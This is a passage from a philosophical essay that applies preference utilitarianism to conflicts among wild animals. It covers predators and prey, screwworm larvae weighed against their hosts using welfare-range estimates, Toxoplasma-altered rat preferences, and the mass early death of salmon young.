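A gazelle on its way to a waterhole is in the same position as the cow. By that argument, it has a reason to live until it has drunk, and then perhaps until it has found shade. But the gazelle may have only a series of short desires, which isn't the same as one desire to live through the five years used in the calculation, so the argument doesn't obviously give it a claim to all five.

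Tomasik asks why, if we count a mouse's wordless wish for its pain to stop, we shouldn't also count an unspoken, longer-term preference against dying. He raises this tentatively, as a challenge to his own earlier view that killing animals painlessly isn't wrong. It is hard to say what would show that an animal had such a preference. The mouse's struggles are good evidence that it wants relief, but a gazelle's flight could equally show a wish to escape the lion or a wish to go on living.

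#### Separating what an animal wants from what is good for it

David Sztybel, another commentator on Singer's chapter, argues that an animal's future can matter to its welfare even if the animal never thinks about it. He compares this to a vet giving a dog an anaesthetic that the dog neither expects nor understands. We can likewise see that a long and happy life would be good for an animal that can't see this for itself. Singer replies that an animal in surgery wants to escape the pain it feels now, whereas an animal that can't think about the future has no preference about its future. He doubts that such an animal has an interest in continuing to live, any more than a possible future animal has an interest in being born.

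McMahan takes a position between the two. In his view, the strength of an individual's interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely the individual's present mind is connected to its mind at that time. Memories, intentions and lasting character traits all strengthen the connection. Even a being with almost none of these has some interest in its future, as long as the same consciousness continues. He supports this with a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. Suppose you learn that within the next hour you will lose all your memories, beliefs and desires, and that someone will then torture your body while your brain is still conscious. It seems rational to fear the torture. McMahan infers that an animal that is not self-aware has an interest in living, but a very weak one.

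This changes the lion-year calculation less than we might expect. Suppose an animal's weak connection to its future reduces the value of each future year to a tenth. If the reduction applies to both the lion and its prey, it cancels out, and the lion's year still has to weigh *k* × *d* times as much as a gazelle's. The reduction favors the lion only if the lion's mind is more closely connected to its future than a gazelle's is, or if the connection fades with time, so that the later of the gazelle's five years count for less. If neither animal has any interest in its future, both sides of the equation are zero, and we can't use it to weigh one animal's preference against the other's.

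#### Whether new preferences can replace old ones

Even a gazelle that wants to live might be replaceable. On a crowded plain, the grass that a dead gazelle would have eaten may keep another one alive. In his review of Singer's book, H. L. A. Hart asked why newly created preferences couldn't outweigh the desire to live, just as existing ones can. If the aim is to maximize preference satisfaction, it shouldn't matter whose preferences they are or when they arose.

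Singer replied that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compared creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it to cancelling that debit. A new gazelle that gets everything it wants cancels only its own debits, not the one left when a lion kills a gazelle that wanted to live.

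McMahan finds this "debit view" untenable. If satisfying a desire only returns us to zero, no satisfied desire is a positive good, and no life could be worth living for the preferences it satisfies. Everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled, so everyone would leave a debit. Singer also saw this problem, which is one reason he added a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. Without that addition, the debit view implies that an empty plain is better than any plain with lions and gazelles, because a fed lion would add no value and every gazelle that died wanting to live would leave a debit.

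### Leaving some preferences out

So far the lion's preference has counted for something, even when it was outweighed. Some utilitarians would refuse to count certain preferences at all. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended preference utilitarianism in 1977, excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our duties to other people rest on general goodwill towards them, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another out of ill will. People with malicious preferences still have a claim on us, but only for their other preferences.

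In his comment on Singer's chapter, the philosopher R. G. Frey shows why someone might want such an exclusion. If millions of people came to want one man dead, and all their desires counted, together they might outweigh his desire to live. Frey also observes that we disregard a rapist's desire entirely instead of weighing it against the victim's.

Singer disagrees, holding that at the most fundamental level all desires go "into the scales", even a sadist's desire to torture. The victim suffers far more from torture than the sadist would from going without it, so the victim's preference outweighs the sadist's. This justifies laws and attitudes that give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. Singer thus reaches Harsanyi's practical conclusion while counting the sadist's desire only when choosing the rules. His argument depends on the number of people involved, however, because the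 preferences of enough sadists might together outweigh those of a single victim.

#### Hunger without malice

Harsanyi's exclusion of sadistic preferences doesn't cover a lion's hunger. A sadist wants the victim to suffer, and would be disappointed to learn that the victim had felt nothing. A lion wants meat, and as far as anyone knows, a gazelle that died without pain would satisfy it just as well. To exclude the lion's hunger, we would have to judge desires by their effects on others, regardless of motive.

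Russell's definition of a "wrong" desire would exclude the gazelle's wish to escape as well as the lion's hunger, because the two conflict. If we excluded every preference that conflicts with another, we would have nothing left to weigh in the cases where weighing is necessary.

Moore came closer than most writers to condemning predators outright. He called them "being-eaters" and "relentless brutes", and blamed them for the bloodiest experiences on Earth. In *The New Ethics* (1907), he told his readers to treat every other being, down to fishes and insects, as they would treat a part of themselves. He also described carnivorous species as "criminal" races because they survive by destroying other animals.

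Moore's own theory of desire doesn't support the word "criminal". In *Better-World Philosophy*, he wrote that desire "has no reason for existence except to be satisfied", and that satisfying any desire is in itself natural and proper. A desire should be held back only if it would interfere with more valuable ones, in the same being or in others. On this theory, a lion's hunger is a legitimate claim outweighed by larger ones. Moore also believed that natural selection had given predators their appetites, so he can hardly have thought that they chose them. And he considered human hunters worse than any other animal because they kill for sport, whereas "even serpents and hyenas" do not. That contrast makes sense only if killing from hunger is less bad than killing for fun.

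Moore's ideal was a world in which nobody's desires conflict with anyone else's, and in which beings help each other get what they want. This is close to what Russell later called compossibility. But Moore doubted that predators could ever belong to such a world. The lion "can not fraternize with the lamb", he wrote, nor the hawk with the sparrow, because evolution through conflict had made their natures largely irreconcilable. He instead proposed a partial union, and listed no wild predators among its likely members. Sheep would contribute their fleece, horses their strength, dogs their fidelity and people their skill.

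Excluding the lion from such a union doesn't require excluding its hunger from the sum. A lion that doesn't eat suffers and then dies. Giving its hunger no weight would mean ignoring that suffering, as though the lion weren't sentient. Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't go that far, since even the sadist's own hunger and pain still count.

Counting the lion's hunger also gives a more reasonable verdict than excluding it, whether *d* is five years or a few days. When *d* is five years, the prey's preferences outweigh the lion's by a wide margin even if its hunger counts in full, so there is no need to exclude it. When *d* is a few days, excluding the hunger would mean letting a lion starve to give each of its victims a few more days of life. A defender of exclusion could still insist that no being should profit from killing another, whatever the numbers, but a preference utilitarian doesn't accept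 a rule against killing as basic, and a lion couldn't follow one.

### Whether hedonism avoids the conflict

A hedonistic utilitarian counts only pleasure and pain, so what matters is how the lion and the gazelle feel, not what they want. This removes the logical conflict, because both animals could be contented without contradiction. Even Russell's two rivals for wealth could both be happy if each believed he had won.

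Hedonism weighs pleasure and pain instead of preferences, but this doesn't make it any easier for both the lion and the gazelle to do well. A lion in the wild can't feel well fed for long unless it eats other animals, and being hunted and killed is usually frightening and painful.

The two theories may not be far apart. For Moore, pleasure is the feeling that comes with satisfying a desire, and pain is a sign that something has blocked a desire. If he was right, a hedonist who adds up the feelings of the lion and its prey is measuring the same conflict by its effects. Tomasik points to people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Their pain doesn't seem very bad to him, so he infers that ordinary pain is bad partly because it involves a wish, perhaps a very simple one, for it to stop, which would mean that the gazelle's pain already includes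 a preference.

The preference and hedonistic views can still differ on the value of the gazelle's lost years. On the preference view, those years count if the gazelle wanted them, whereas on the hedonistic view they count if they would have been pleasant, even if the gazelle never thought about them. The hedonistic view avoids the question of whether a gazelle can want to go on living, but it raises the question of whether a gazelle's life is good.

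Suppose a lion's year contains 10 units of pleasure, net of pain, and a gazelle's contains 2. With *k* at 15 and *d* at 5, a year of hunting takes 75 years of life from the prey. They lose 150 units of pleasure, plus whatever they suffer in being killed, while the lion gains 10. But if a gazelle's year contains slightly more pain than pleasure, say −1 unit, the lion spares its victims 75 units of misery. The hunting would then do more good than harm if the deaths themselves caused less than 85 units of suffering. A larger *d*, which counted against the lion before, would now count in its favour. To do the sum, a hedonist needs to know at least whether the gazelle's figure is above or below zero, and nobody knows how to measure these units in a wild gazelle.

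Singer later moved from preference utilitarianism to hedonism. Tomasik reports that Singer said in a podcast interview that he had moved closer to Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who held that only conscious experience is good in itself. Singer now thinks that only consciously experienced events matter, although he takes these to include more than raw pleasure and pain. On this view, satisfying an animal's preference without its knowledge no longer counts for anything. The change makes little difference to a chase, because both the lion and the gazelle experience the outcome.

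In all three editions of *Practical Ethics*, Singer counted preference utilitarianism's ability to explain why self-aware beings aren't replaceable as an advantage, which he seems to have given up by adopting hedonism. McMahan argues that Singer lost nothing by the change, because the explanation never worked. He thinks whether a being is replaceable depends on whether a theory counts the good that comes from bringing new beings into existence, not on whether it measures that good in pleasure or in satisfied preferences.

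McMahan's distinction also applies to the lion. If only effects on animals that exist anyway count, no later birth can make up for the years each victim loses, and *k* × *d* is the right measure. If new lives count too, we have to compare the whole plain with and without the lion. Suppose that 1,000 impala live there either way, because each one the lion kills leaves grass for another that would otherwise have died or never been born. The number of impala-years is then the same in both cases, even if every animal the lion kills loses five years. The hunting matters only through the fear and pain it causes and any difference it makes to how well the impala live.

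## The screwworm and its host: many small animals against one large one

A lion kills many animals to keep itself alive, whereas hundreds of screwworm maggots can feed in the wound of one large animal. A rule that gives equal weight to every animal's preferences will therefore tend to favor the lion's prey over the lion, but the maggots over their host.

In 1860 Charles Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray that he could not believe a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created ichneumon wasps, whose larvae feed "within the living bodies of caterpillars". Parasites pose a different problem for a preference theorist, who must decide how much the larva's hunger and the host's distress each count.

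### How a screwworm lives

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living warm-blooded animals. The US Department of Agriculture's brochure *New World Screwworm* explains that the smell of an open wound attracts the female, who lays her eggs along its edge. A tick bite or the navel of a newborn calf is large enough. Penn State Extension's *Understanding the New World Screwworm* puts the usual number of eggs at 100 to 300. They hatch in six to eight hours, and the larvae burrow into the flesh and feed for five to seven days. Then they drop to the ground and turn into adult flies in the soil over another week or so.

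Feeding enlarges the wound, which attracts more females. In High Plains Journal's *What is New World screwworm, and why are they dangerous?* (2025), Sonja Swiger of Texas A&M University says that several flies may use the same wound and together lay thousands of eggs. *A chromosomal-scale reference genome of the New World Screwworm, Cochliomyia hominivorax* describes the injuries as very destructive. Bacteria often infect them, and without prompt treatment the host can die of blood poisoning.

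A screwworm larva needs to feed on living flesh for about a week but, unlike a lion, doesn't need its victim to die. The species is an obligate parasite, so in nature its larvae can't grow up on anything but living flesh.

### Sterile flies and the outbreak of 2026

People fight the screwworm mainly by rearing enormous numbers of the flies in factories, sterilizing them with radiation and releasing them from aircraft or on the ground. A wild female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs will hatch. When most of the males in an area are sterile, each generation is smaller than the last.

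This method had apparently cleared the United States by 1966, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*. But cases later rose from 473 confirmed in 1971 to nearly 100,000 the next year, according to *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, a CNN report carried by KSL. The campaign continued, and the United States and its neighbours eventually pushed the fly south as far as Panama, where regular releases of sterile flies kept it from returning.

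The barrier failed in 2023. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*, updated in late October 2026, reports that the fly has since reached every country in Central America, as well as Mexico. Those countries have counted more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. On 3 June 2026, the US Department of Agriculture confirmed the outbreak's first animal case in the United States.

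US cases stayed low over the summer, with only four in August, then rose quickly. By mid-November officials had recorded 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 53 of them that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). The fly was still spreading at the end of the month, and Davies (2026) reported in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response. Scott (2026) reported in *More New World screwworm cases are detected* that on 2 December all three states still had restrictions on moving livestock.

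In the 1960s and 1970s the United States released about 500 million sterile flies a week, but it later closed the factories. In August, USDA (2026) listed a plant in Panama producing about 100 million a week, one in Mexico working up to the same number, and one under construction in Texas that should produce 300 million. If all three reach capacity, production will return to its old level.

### Weighing 250 larvae against a pig

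Suppose a screwworm lays 250 eggs in a cut on a pig's ear, and all hatch. A vet can kill the larvae or leave them to feed. To keep the comparison simple, assume that treating the wound takes every larva from the best state it can be in to the worst, and that not treating it does the same to the pig. Whether the vet should treat the wound then depends only on how much each animal counts.

#### Equal votes and equal scales

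If every animal's preferences count equally, those of the 250 larvae outweigh those of their one host. By the same rule, the preferences of the ants in a garden would outweigh those of the family in the house.

Putting every animal's preferences on a common scale from 0 to 1 gives the same result here as a vote, because every animal has its whole scale at stake. The two methods differ when animals have only part of it at stake. If the vet could move the larvae to another food, and each lost only a tenth of its scale, their combined loss would fall from 250 to 25, while the vote would still be 250 to 1. The pig would lose either way, because its loss can never be more than 1, however badly it suffers.

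#### Counting neurons

Someone who finds this absurd might weight animals by the size of their nervous systems. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives the number of neurons in several animals as a fraction of the number in a human. The figure for a pig is 0.00535. There is no figure for a screwworm maggot, but two other insects can serve as rough stand-ins. The black soldier fly, which belongs to the same order, is at 0.000004, and the silkworm, a moth larva, is at 0.00001.

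With the soldier fly's figure, the 250 larvae add up to 0.001, and the pig outweighs them by about five to one. With the silkworm's figure, they add up to 0.0025, and the pig outweighs them by about two to one. A badly infested wound could reverse either result, since about 1,340 larvae would match the pig on the first figure and about 535 on the second.

This method assumes that feelings or desires become stronger in proportion to the number of neurons, which nobody has shown. Many neurons do other work, such as controlling muscles, and a large body has more muscle to control. The method also makes one human count as much as 187 pigs, which few people who worry about animals would accept without further argument.

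#### Estimating welfare ranges

The best-known attempt to do better is a project at the research organization Rethink Priorities, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. It estimates each species' "welfare range", the difference between the best and the worst that a member can feel at a given time, and sets the human range at 1. If an animal's range is 0.5, its best and worst experiences are about half as intense as ours.

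Nobody can measure this intensity directly, so the researchers looked for abilities that might go with it. They reviewed the literature on more than 100 traits in 11 farmed species. One trait was reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward. They combined the results in several mathematical models, ran each model thousands of times to allow for uncertainty, and reduced every estimate by the chance that the species isn't sentient.

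The median estimate is 0.515 for pigs, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. If the estimate for a screwworm larva is the same as for a black soldier fly, 250 larvae add up to 3.25, far more than the pig's 0.515. If it is the same as for a silkworm, they add up to 0.5, slightly less than the pig's.

| Method | Pig | One larva | 250 larvae | Which side it favours | Larvae needed to match the pig |
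|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, one vote | 1 | 1 | 250 | Larvae | 1 |
| Same scale for every animal | 1 | 1 | 250 | Larvae | 1 |
| Neurons, using the soldier fly | 0.00535 | 0.000004 | 0.001 | Pig | About 1,340 |
| Neurons, using the silkworm | 0.00535 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | Pig | 535 |
| Welfare range, using the soldier fly | 0.515 | 0.013 | 3.25 | Larvae | 40 |
| Welfare range, using the silkworm | 0.515 | 0.002 | 0.5 | Pig, barely | 258 |

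The pig's narrow win in the last row is less secure than it looks. Silkworms score low partly because the researchers thought them unlikely to be sentient. Duffy explains that the researchers had no earlier estimate for silkworms, so they started from the one for earthworms. They also treated unstudied traits as absent, which lowers the scores of little-known animals. The method can barely handle adult insects, and it probably can't handle caterpillars.

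It also matters which average we use. A median ignores how high the highest estimates go. A preference utilitarian who wants the best expected result should use the mean, which takes into account a small chance of rich experience. Duffy's means are 0.484 for pigs, 0.044 for soldier flies and 0.018 for silkworms. On those figures, 27 silkworm-like larvae would match the pig.

Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders, and they rest on the assumption that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, which a preference theorist doesn't share. The researchers think dropping this assumption might cut their estimates for animals by about two-thirds. But if the pig's and the larva's figures fall by the same proportion, the ratio between them doesn't change. The researchers also left out an "Equality Model" because critics could accuse it of favouring animals, though including it would have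 shifted the comparison in the larvae's favour.

#### Counting time as well

All these figures compare animals at a single moment. A pig that dies of an infected wound may lose years of life, while a larva has only weeks to lose.

Suppose the pig would have lived another five years, or 260 weeks. A larva that survives to the end of its natural life has about five weeks left: one in the wound, one in the soil and three as a fly. The pig then loses 52 times as much time as each larva, so we must multiply every number in the last column of the table by 52. With equal votes, 52 larvae match the pig, so 250 still outweigh it. With the median welfare ranges, matching the pig takes about 2,060 soldier-fly-like larvae or 13,400 silkworm-like ones. The 250 larvae are too few in either case, although several egg masses in one wound might be enough if the larvae are soldier-fly-like. Five weeks is a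 generous estimate, because most larvae die much sooner.

The larvae's case is far weaker if their future doesn't count. Singer holds that only self-aware beings can want to go on living. If so, a maggot surely has no preference about next week, and killing it thwarts only what it wants while it is dying. If that takes ten minutes, the 250 larvae suffer for about 42 hours in total. An untreated pig might suffer for a week, or 168 hours, and this counts against leaving it untreated whether or not the pig has preferences about its future. Even if a minute of a maggot's suffering matters as much as a minute of a pig's, the pig's suffering outweighs the larvae's by four to one.

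With 3,000 larvae in the wound, the total would be 500 hours, and the larvae would again outweigh the pig if a larva's minute counted as much as a pig's. But if it counted for less than a third as much, the vet should still treat the wound.

### Whether a maggot feels anything

If screwworm larvae aren't sentient, an infested wound involves only the host's preferences, and it poses no more of a problem for preference-based ethics than a bacterial infection does.

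A maggot reacts to damage, but it is unclear whether it feels pain or has only nociception, the unconscious detection and avoidance of harmful things. In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six large groups of insects, using eight criteria. Some criteria concern the nervous system, such as whether damage sensors connect to parts of the brain that combine information from different senses. Others concern behaviour, such as whether the animal protects an injured spot or will put up with something harmful for a large enough reward.

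Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight criteria, as many as any group in the review. Their larvae met three or four. No insect clearly failed any criterion, but many of the criteria have never been tested in larvae. Under the framework, meeting three or four criteria counts as "substantial evidence for pain", a label that may make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Birch, who co-wrote the review, still left insect larvae off his list of sentience candidates two years later.

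One experiment on fruit fly larvae illustrates how hard the results are to interpret. Fruit flies can't normally detect capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* describes a Korean team that gave some flies the human capsaicin receptor, placing it in the nerve cells that detect damage. Ordinary larvae didn't react when the researchers brushed capsaicin on them, but the modified larvae curled up, rolled and thrashed. This shows that those nerve cells trigger the rolling, but a reflex could explain it as well as pain could.

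Flexible behaviour is better evidence. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, point to tobacco hornworm caterpillars, which seem to tend the exact place where a leg is injured. They also discuss bumblebees, which will tolerate unpleasant heat to reach sugar water and appear to weigh the two from memory. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* looks for the nerve pathways behind both immediate escape and longer avoidance in adult fruit flies. But an adult fly has to find food, mates and somewhere to lay its eggs, while a screwworm larva lives inside its food, so the larva may have much less use for learning and for weighing one thing against another.

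Sceptics add that even a modest capacity for pain would need some neurons, and that an insect with few to spare might gain nothing from it, since simple circuits can produce useful behaviour without feeling. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how many neurons pain requires, which nobody knows.

#### Acting without knowing

One way to deal with the uncertainty is to multiply. If the chance that a larva is sentient is *p*, and a sentient larva counts for a fraction *w* of a pig, then *n* larvae count for

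*p* × *n* × *w* pigs.

With 250 larvae and *w* equal to 1, the larvae outweigh the pig whenever *p* is above 0.4 per cent. Duffy's median estimates of the probability of sentience are about 22 per cent for black soldier flies and 4 per cent for silkworms, both well above that. So someone who gives all sentient animals equal weight can't escape the problem just by doubting that maggots are sentient. The doubt would have to be very strong. (The published welfare ranges already include this probability, so multiplying them by *p* again would count it twice.)

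The multiplication does not show that the 250 larvae are almost certainly either all sentient or all not. With *p* at 4 per cent, a vet who left the wound alone would have a 96 per cent chance of letting the pig suffer for the sake of animals that feel nothing. Someone who wants the best expected result should accept that gamble if its expected value is higher, but someone who cares more about avoiding a certain harm that is probably pointless may refuse. Preference utilitarianism in its usual form does not allow for such caution.

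In practice the vet has an easier choice, because killing the larvae quickly has very little downside and greatly reduces their suffering if they can feel.

### Feeding larvae without a host

Screwworm factories feed their larvae an artificial diet because they could not produce 100 million flies a week on live cattle. The Florida Entomological Society notes that these larvae weigh considerably less than the 90 to 120 milligrams they reach on a live host, but they still develop into flies. *SIT 2.0*, a commentary on genetically engineered screwworms, describes a strain in which the females die unless the factory adds the antibiotic tetracycline to their food.

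Because a screwworm larva can grow on prepared food, it doesn't need a living host. The obstacle to larva and host both getting what they need is therefore practical rather than biological. A wild female lays her eggs on a deer or a calf, and nobody can collect the larvae and feed them.

The larvae still live indirectly on other animals, because the standard diets contain dried cattle blood, egg and milk powder. A recipe without animal products might solve that. The larvae's lower weight also suggests that they aren't getting everything they would from a wound, though it is unclear whether they want what they are missing.

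Feeding wild larvae would also be self-defeating. A female can lay up to 3,000 eggs in her life, so if people fed all her young, they would soon have far more larvae to feed. The factories avoid this only because they sterilize the flies.

For an ethics based on preferences, sterilization has the advantage that it stops larvae from eating living animals without starving any larvae, because the eggs never hatch. The wild female still mates and lays her eggs, and nothing suggests that she can tell they are infertile. Her preference is satisfied if she wants only to mate and lay, but thwarted without her knowing if she wants offspring.

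### Whether to make the screwworm extinct

Releasing sterile flies works only while the factories keep running, as the last three years have shown. Genetic engineering might do more, for example through a gene drive, which is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive that made females infertile could in principle spread through a wild population by itself and wipe it out.

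In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, published in *Science*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked what could justify deliberately eliminating a species. The group included philosophers, ecologists and conservation biologists. According to Texas A&M University (2025), where one of the philosophers works, they considered screwworms, mosquitoes and invasive rodents, and concluded that deliberate extinction is acceptable only rarely. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* adds that "mere economic interest would not suffice". Most of the group supported efforts to make the screwworm extinct.

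A preference utilitarian would reach that conclusion for a different reason. A species has no preferences, so its extinction matters only through its effects on individuals. Stopping the flies from breeding thwarts no larva's preferences, because the larvae never exist, and it spares many hosts. On Singer's debit view, the fly's extinction is close to ideal, because every larva that starves or dies in a treated wound leaves a debit.

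The same theorist would find it hard to accept the group's remark about economic interest as a basic principle, because ranchers' desire to stay in business counts like any other preference. CNN reports an estimate that the fly could do $2.5 billion of damage in the American Southwest alone. The remark makes more sense as a rule of thumb, since people with money at stake are easily tempted to underestimate the risks of something they can't undo.

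Someone who thinks that new lives count must also weigh the satisfactions that the screwworm's extinction would prevent. If a larva enjoys its week of feeding, these are small but enormous in number, and the table of weights matters again. If larvae and pigs have equal weight, the pleasure of 250 well-fed larvae might outweigh the suffering of one pig, in which case people ought to protect the screwworm. Hardly anyone will accept this, which is a reason to doubt equal weights, or to doubt that creating satisfied beings makes up for harming existing ones.

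Another objection is that a deer that escapes screwworms will still die of something else, perhaps starvation or a predator, and perhaps just as painfully. The benefit of extinction to each host is therefore how much worse death by screwworm is than the later death, plus whatever value the extra life has. A ranch calf's later death may be quick, but nobody has good figures for wild animals. Being eaten alive for a week is probably worse than most alternatives, which favours extinction, but saving many deer could also leave more of them competing for the same food.

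Other critics hold that a species has value of its own, whatever it does to individuals. Preference utilitarianism gives no direct weight to that value. It can count the wishes of people who want the screwworm to exist somewhere, and those people might accept a frozen stock that could be used to revive the species if its loss turned out to be a mistake. But a frozen stock would not satisfy someone who believes that a living species in its habitat is valuable in itself.

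### A parasite that changes what its host wants

The pig wants to be rid of the maggots, and nothing they do changes that. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, raises a stranger problem because it seems to change its host's preferences. It can reproduce sexually only in cats, but it also infects rats and mice, and it can return to a cat that eats an infected rodent.

The Oxford zoologists Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald tested the parasite's effects in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000). They put rats in outdoor pens with a different smell in each corner: the rat's own, a neutral one, rabbit urine and cat urine. Uninfected rats avoided the corner that smelled of cat. Infected rats avoided it much less, and some seemed to prefer it. Later experiments with mice suggest that the parasite may make rodents less cautious in general, rather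 than changing only their response to cats.

Nobody thinks a single-celled parasite has preferences, so the conflict is still between the cat and the rat. But does the rat's new liking for the cat's smell count as the rat's own preference?

The parasite's role in weakening the rat's fear can't be the whole reason to discount the resulting preference, since the rat didn't choose its original fear either. Natural selection produced that fear, just as it produced the parasite's ability to weaken it. If only chosen preferences counted, no animal's preferences would count.

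A better test is to ask what the rat would want if it knew more. Theorists who count only fully informed desires would discount the attraction, because it leads the rat towards a cat it would want to avoid if it knew the cat was there. This test is hard to apply to an animal that can't take in the information, because we would have to imagine a much cleverer rat, and it isn't obvious that what the cleverer rat wanted would be good for the real one.

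A preference theorist can handle the case more simply by counting the attraction in full. An infected rat may like the smell of a cat without wishing to be eaten, and it can investigate the smell safely if there is no cat in the pen. If there is one, the rat will still want to get away once the cat seizes it, and that wish is presumably far stronger than its curiosity. Keeping infected rats away from cats therefore protects their stronger preference, even though it frustrates the weaker one.

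This reply would fail if a parasite also removed the wish to escape. If an infection made a gazelle walk up to a lion and lie down, wanting to be eaten and feeling no pain, both animals' preferences could be satisfied, and a theory that counts only actual preferences would give no grounds for objecting. A theorist who finds this disturbing has to say that the infection harmed the gazelle before the lion touched it, either because it frustrated what the gazelle used to want or because a longer life would have been good for the gazelle whether it wanted one or not. The first explanation counts preferences that no longer exist, and the second abandons the claim that welfare depends only on preferences.

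## Salmon eggs: more young than can survive

Animals' preferences can conflict even without predation or parasitism. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Atlantic Salmon*, a female Atlantic salmon lays an average of 7,500 eggs in riverbed gravel. No river could support that many adults for every female that spawns in it, so nearly all the young must die before they breed, even if no predator eats them.

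### How many must die

In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a female lays 7,500 eggs in her life, the other 7,498, or 99.97 per cent, die before breeding. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound reports that many Atlantic salmon spawn again. If a second spawning brings the total to 15,000 eggs, still only two on average survive to breed, so the share that dies is slightly higher.

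If every egg became a breeding adult, one pair of salmon would have 7,500 offspring, 28 million grandchildren and 105 billion great-grandchildren. The population would run out of food and space long before it grew that large. Ecologists call the largest population that a place can support over time its carrying capacity. Once a population has reached it, young adults can only replace those that die.

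Carrying capacity limits how many salmon survive, but it doesn't determine what kills the rest. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being* lists accidents, starvation and disease as causes of death. In a river at carrying capacity, saving young fish from one of these mostly means that more die from the others.

Most of the deaths come early. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Salmon Facts (Eggs)* reports that only around 15 per cent of salmon eggs hatch, which would leave 1,125 hatchlings out of 7,500 eggs. A Bangor Daily News report carried by Saving Seafood gives an estimate for the East Machias River in Maine, where about 240,000 eggs should produce some 2,000 smolts (young salmon mature enough to go to sea). At that rate, 7,500 eggs would produce about 62 smolts, and 60 of those would die before breeding. These figures come from different places and partly from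 different species of salmon, so they are only a rough guide.

### Why no division of the food satisfies everyone

Suppose a stream has no predators or disease, each hatchling wants only enough to eat, and there is food to raise 62 of the 1,125. If they share it equally, each gets less than 6 per cent of what it needs and they all starve. If 62 of them take everything, the other 1,063 starve, and feeding any one of those would mean letting one of the 62 starve instead.

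One lion and one gazelle are enough for a conflict. Among the hatchlings, a conflict takes at least 63, because any 62 of them can all have what they want.

Moral weights helped somewhat in comparing a pig with maggots, but they can't help us choose between the hatchlings, which are the same species and age and want the same thing equally badly. A preference utilitarian would feed as many as possible and would have no reason to favour one group of 62 over another.

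More food would end the conflict, so it isn't a logical one. For a single generation it is only practical, because someone could add food to the stream. But if all the young survived to breed, each generation would need 3,750 times as much food as the one before. No supply could keep up as long as salmon breed the way they do, so the conflict is biological.

### When a young fish starts to want anything

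A newly laid egg has no brain and wants nothing. The eggs hatch over the winter into alevins, tiny fish that hide in the gravel for a few months and live off a yolk sac. PBS explains that they emerge as fry and begin to feed themselves only after they have absorbed the yolk. So alevins may want to be safe, but they don't yet compete for food.

Nobody knows where in this sequence sentience begins. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, cite a range across species from before hatching to several months after birth. They think that a larva with an undeveloped brain and sense organs is unlikely to feel as much as an adult. They also offer an evolutionary reason for doubt, which is that a brain that can suffer takes resources to grow and maintain, and this is worthwhile only if suffering helps the animal to act better. If luck decides which hatchlings live, the ability to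 suffer does little to help them.

That reasoning seems stronger for alevins than for fry. A flood that shifts the gravel kills alevins whatever they do, but fry have to find food and avoid larger fish, and feelings might help with both.

The table uses the rough survival figures above to show how much depends on the answer.

| If sentience begins at | Young that ever have preferences | Of these, die before breeding | Deaths for each one that breeds |
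|---|---|---|---|
| Laying | 7,500 | 7,498 | 3,749 |
| Hatching | 1,125 | 1,123 | About 560 |
| Leaving for the sea | 62 | 60 | 30 |

If sentience begins at hatching, 85 per cent of the deaths thwart no preferences. If it begins when the fish leave for the sea, over 99 per cent of the deaths thwart none, and the conflict is about as large as for a mammal that has 62 young in its lifetime. The fish hunt for food in the river for two years, and it is hard to believe that they do so without wanting it, so the true figure probably lies between those two.

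### Whether early deaths make wild lives bad on balance

If most animals die soon after birth, most wild lives might contain more suffering than enjoyment. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for this in 1995 with a mathematical model. He called one of its results the "Buddhist Premise". Groff summarises it as the claim that, under reasonable conditions, suffering exceeds enjoyment for the average wild animal. Browning and Veit say that many animal ethicists later cited the model as scientific proof.

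The proof contained a mistake. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, a talk on a paper he wrote with Ng, Groff explains that the original conclusion no longer follows once the mistake is corrected. The corrected model doesn't settle whether suffering or enjoyment predominates, and enjoyment may predominate in some species.

A much simpler model than theirs shows how either enjoyment or suffering can outweigh the other. Suppose an animal feels enjoyment *E* when it succeeds at something and suffering *S* when it fails, and that the gap between the two, *E* + *S*, motivates it. Both feelings use energy, so natural selection favours producing a given gap with as little energy as possible. If nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds, the animal suffers nine times as often as it feels enjoyment, so mild suffering and strong enjoyment use less energy than the reverse.

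How mild the suffering is depends on how steeply the resources a feeling requires rise with its intensity. If they rise with the square of the intensity, the mix that requires the least is *E* = 9*S*, and total enjoyment and suffering over ten attempts are equal. If they rise with the cube, *E* = 3*S*, and there is three times as much suffering as enjoyment. If they rise with the power of 1.5, *E* = 81*S*, and there is nine times as much enjoyment as suffering. Nobody has measured these requirements in any animal.

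#### Horta's cod

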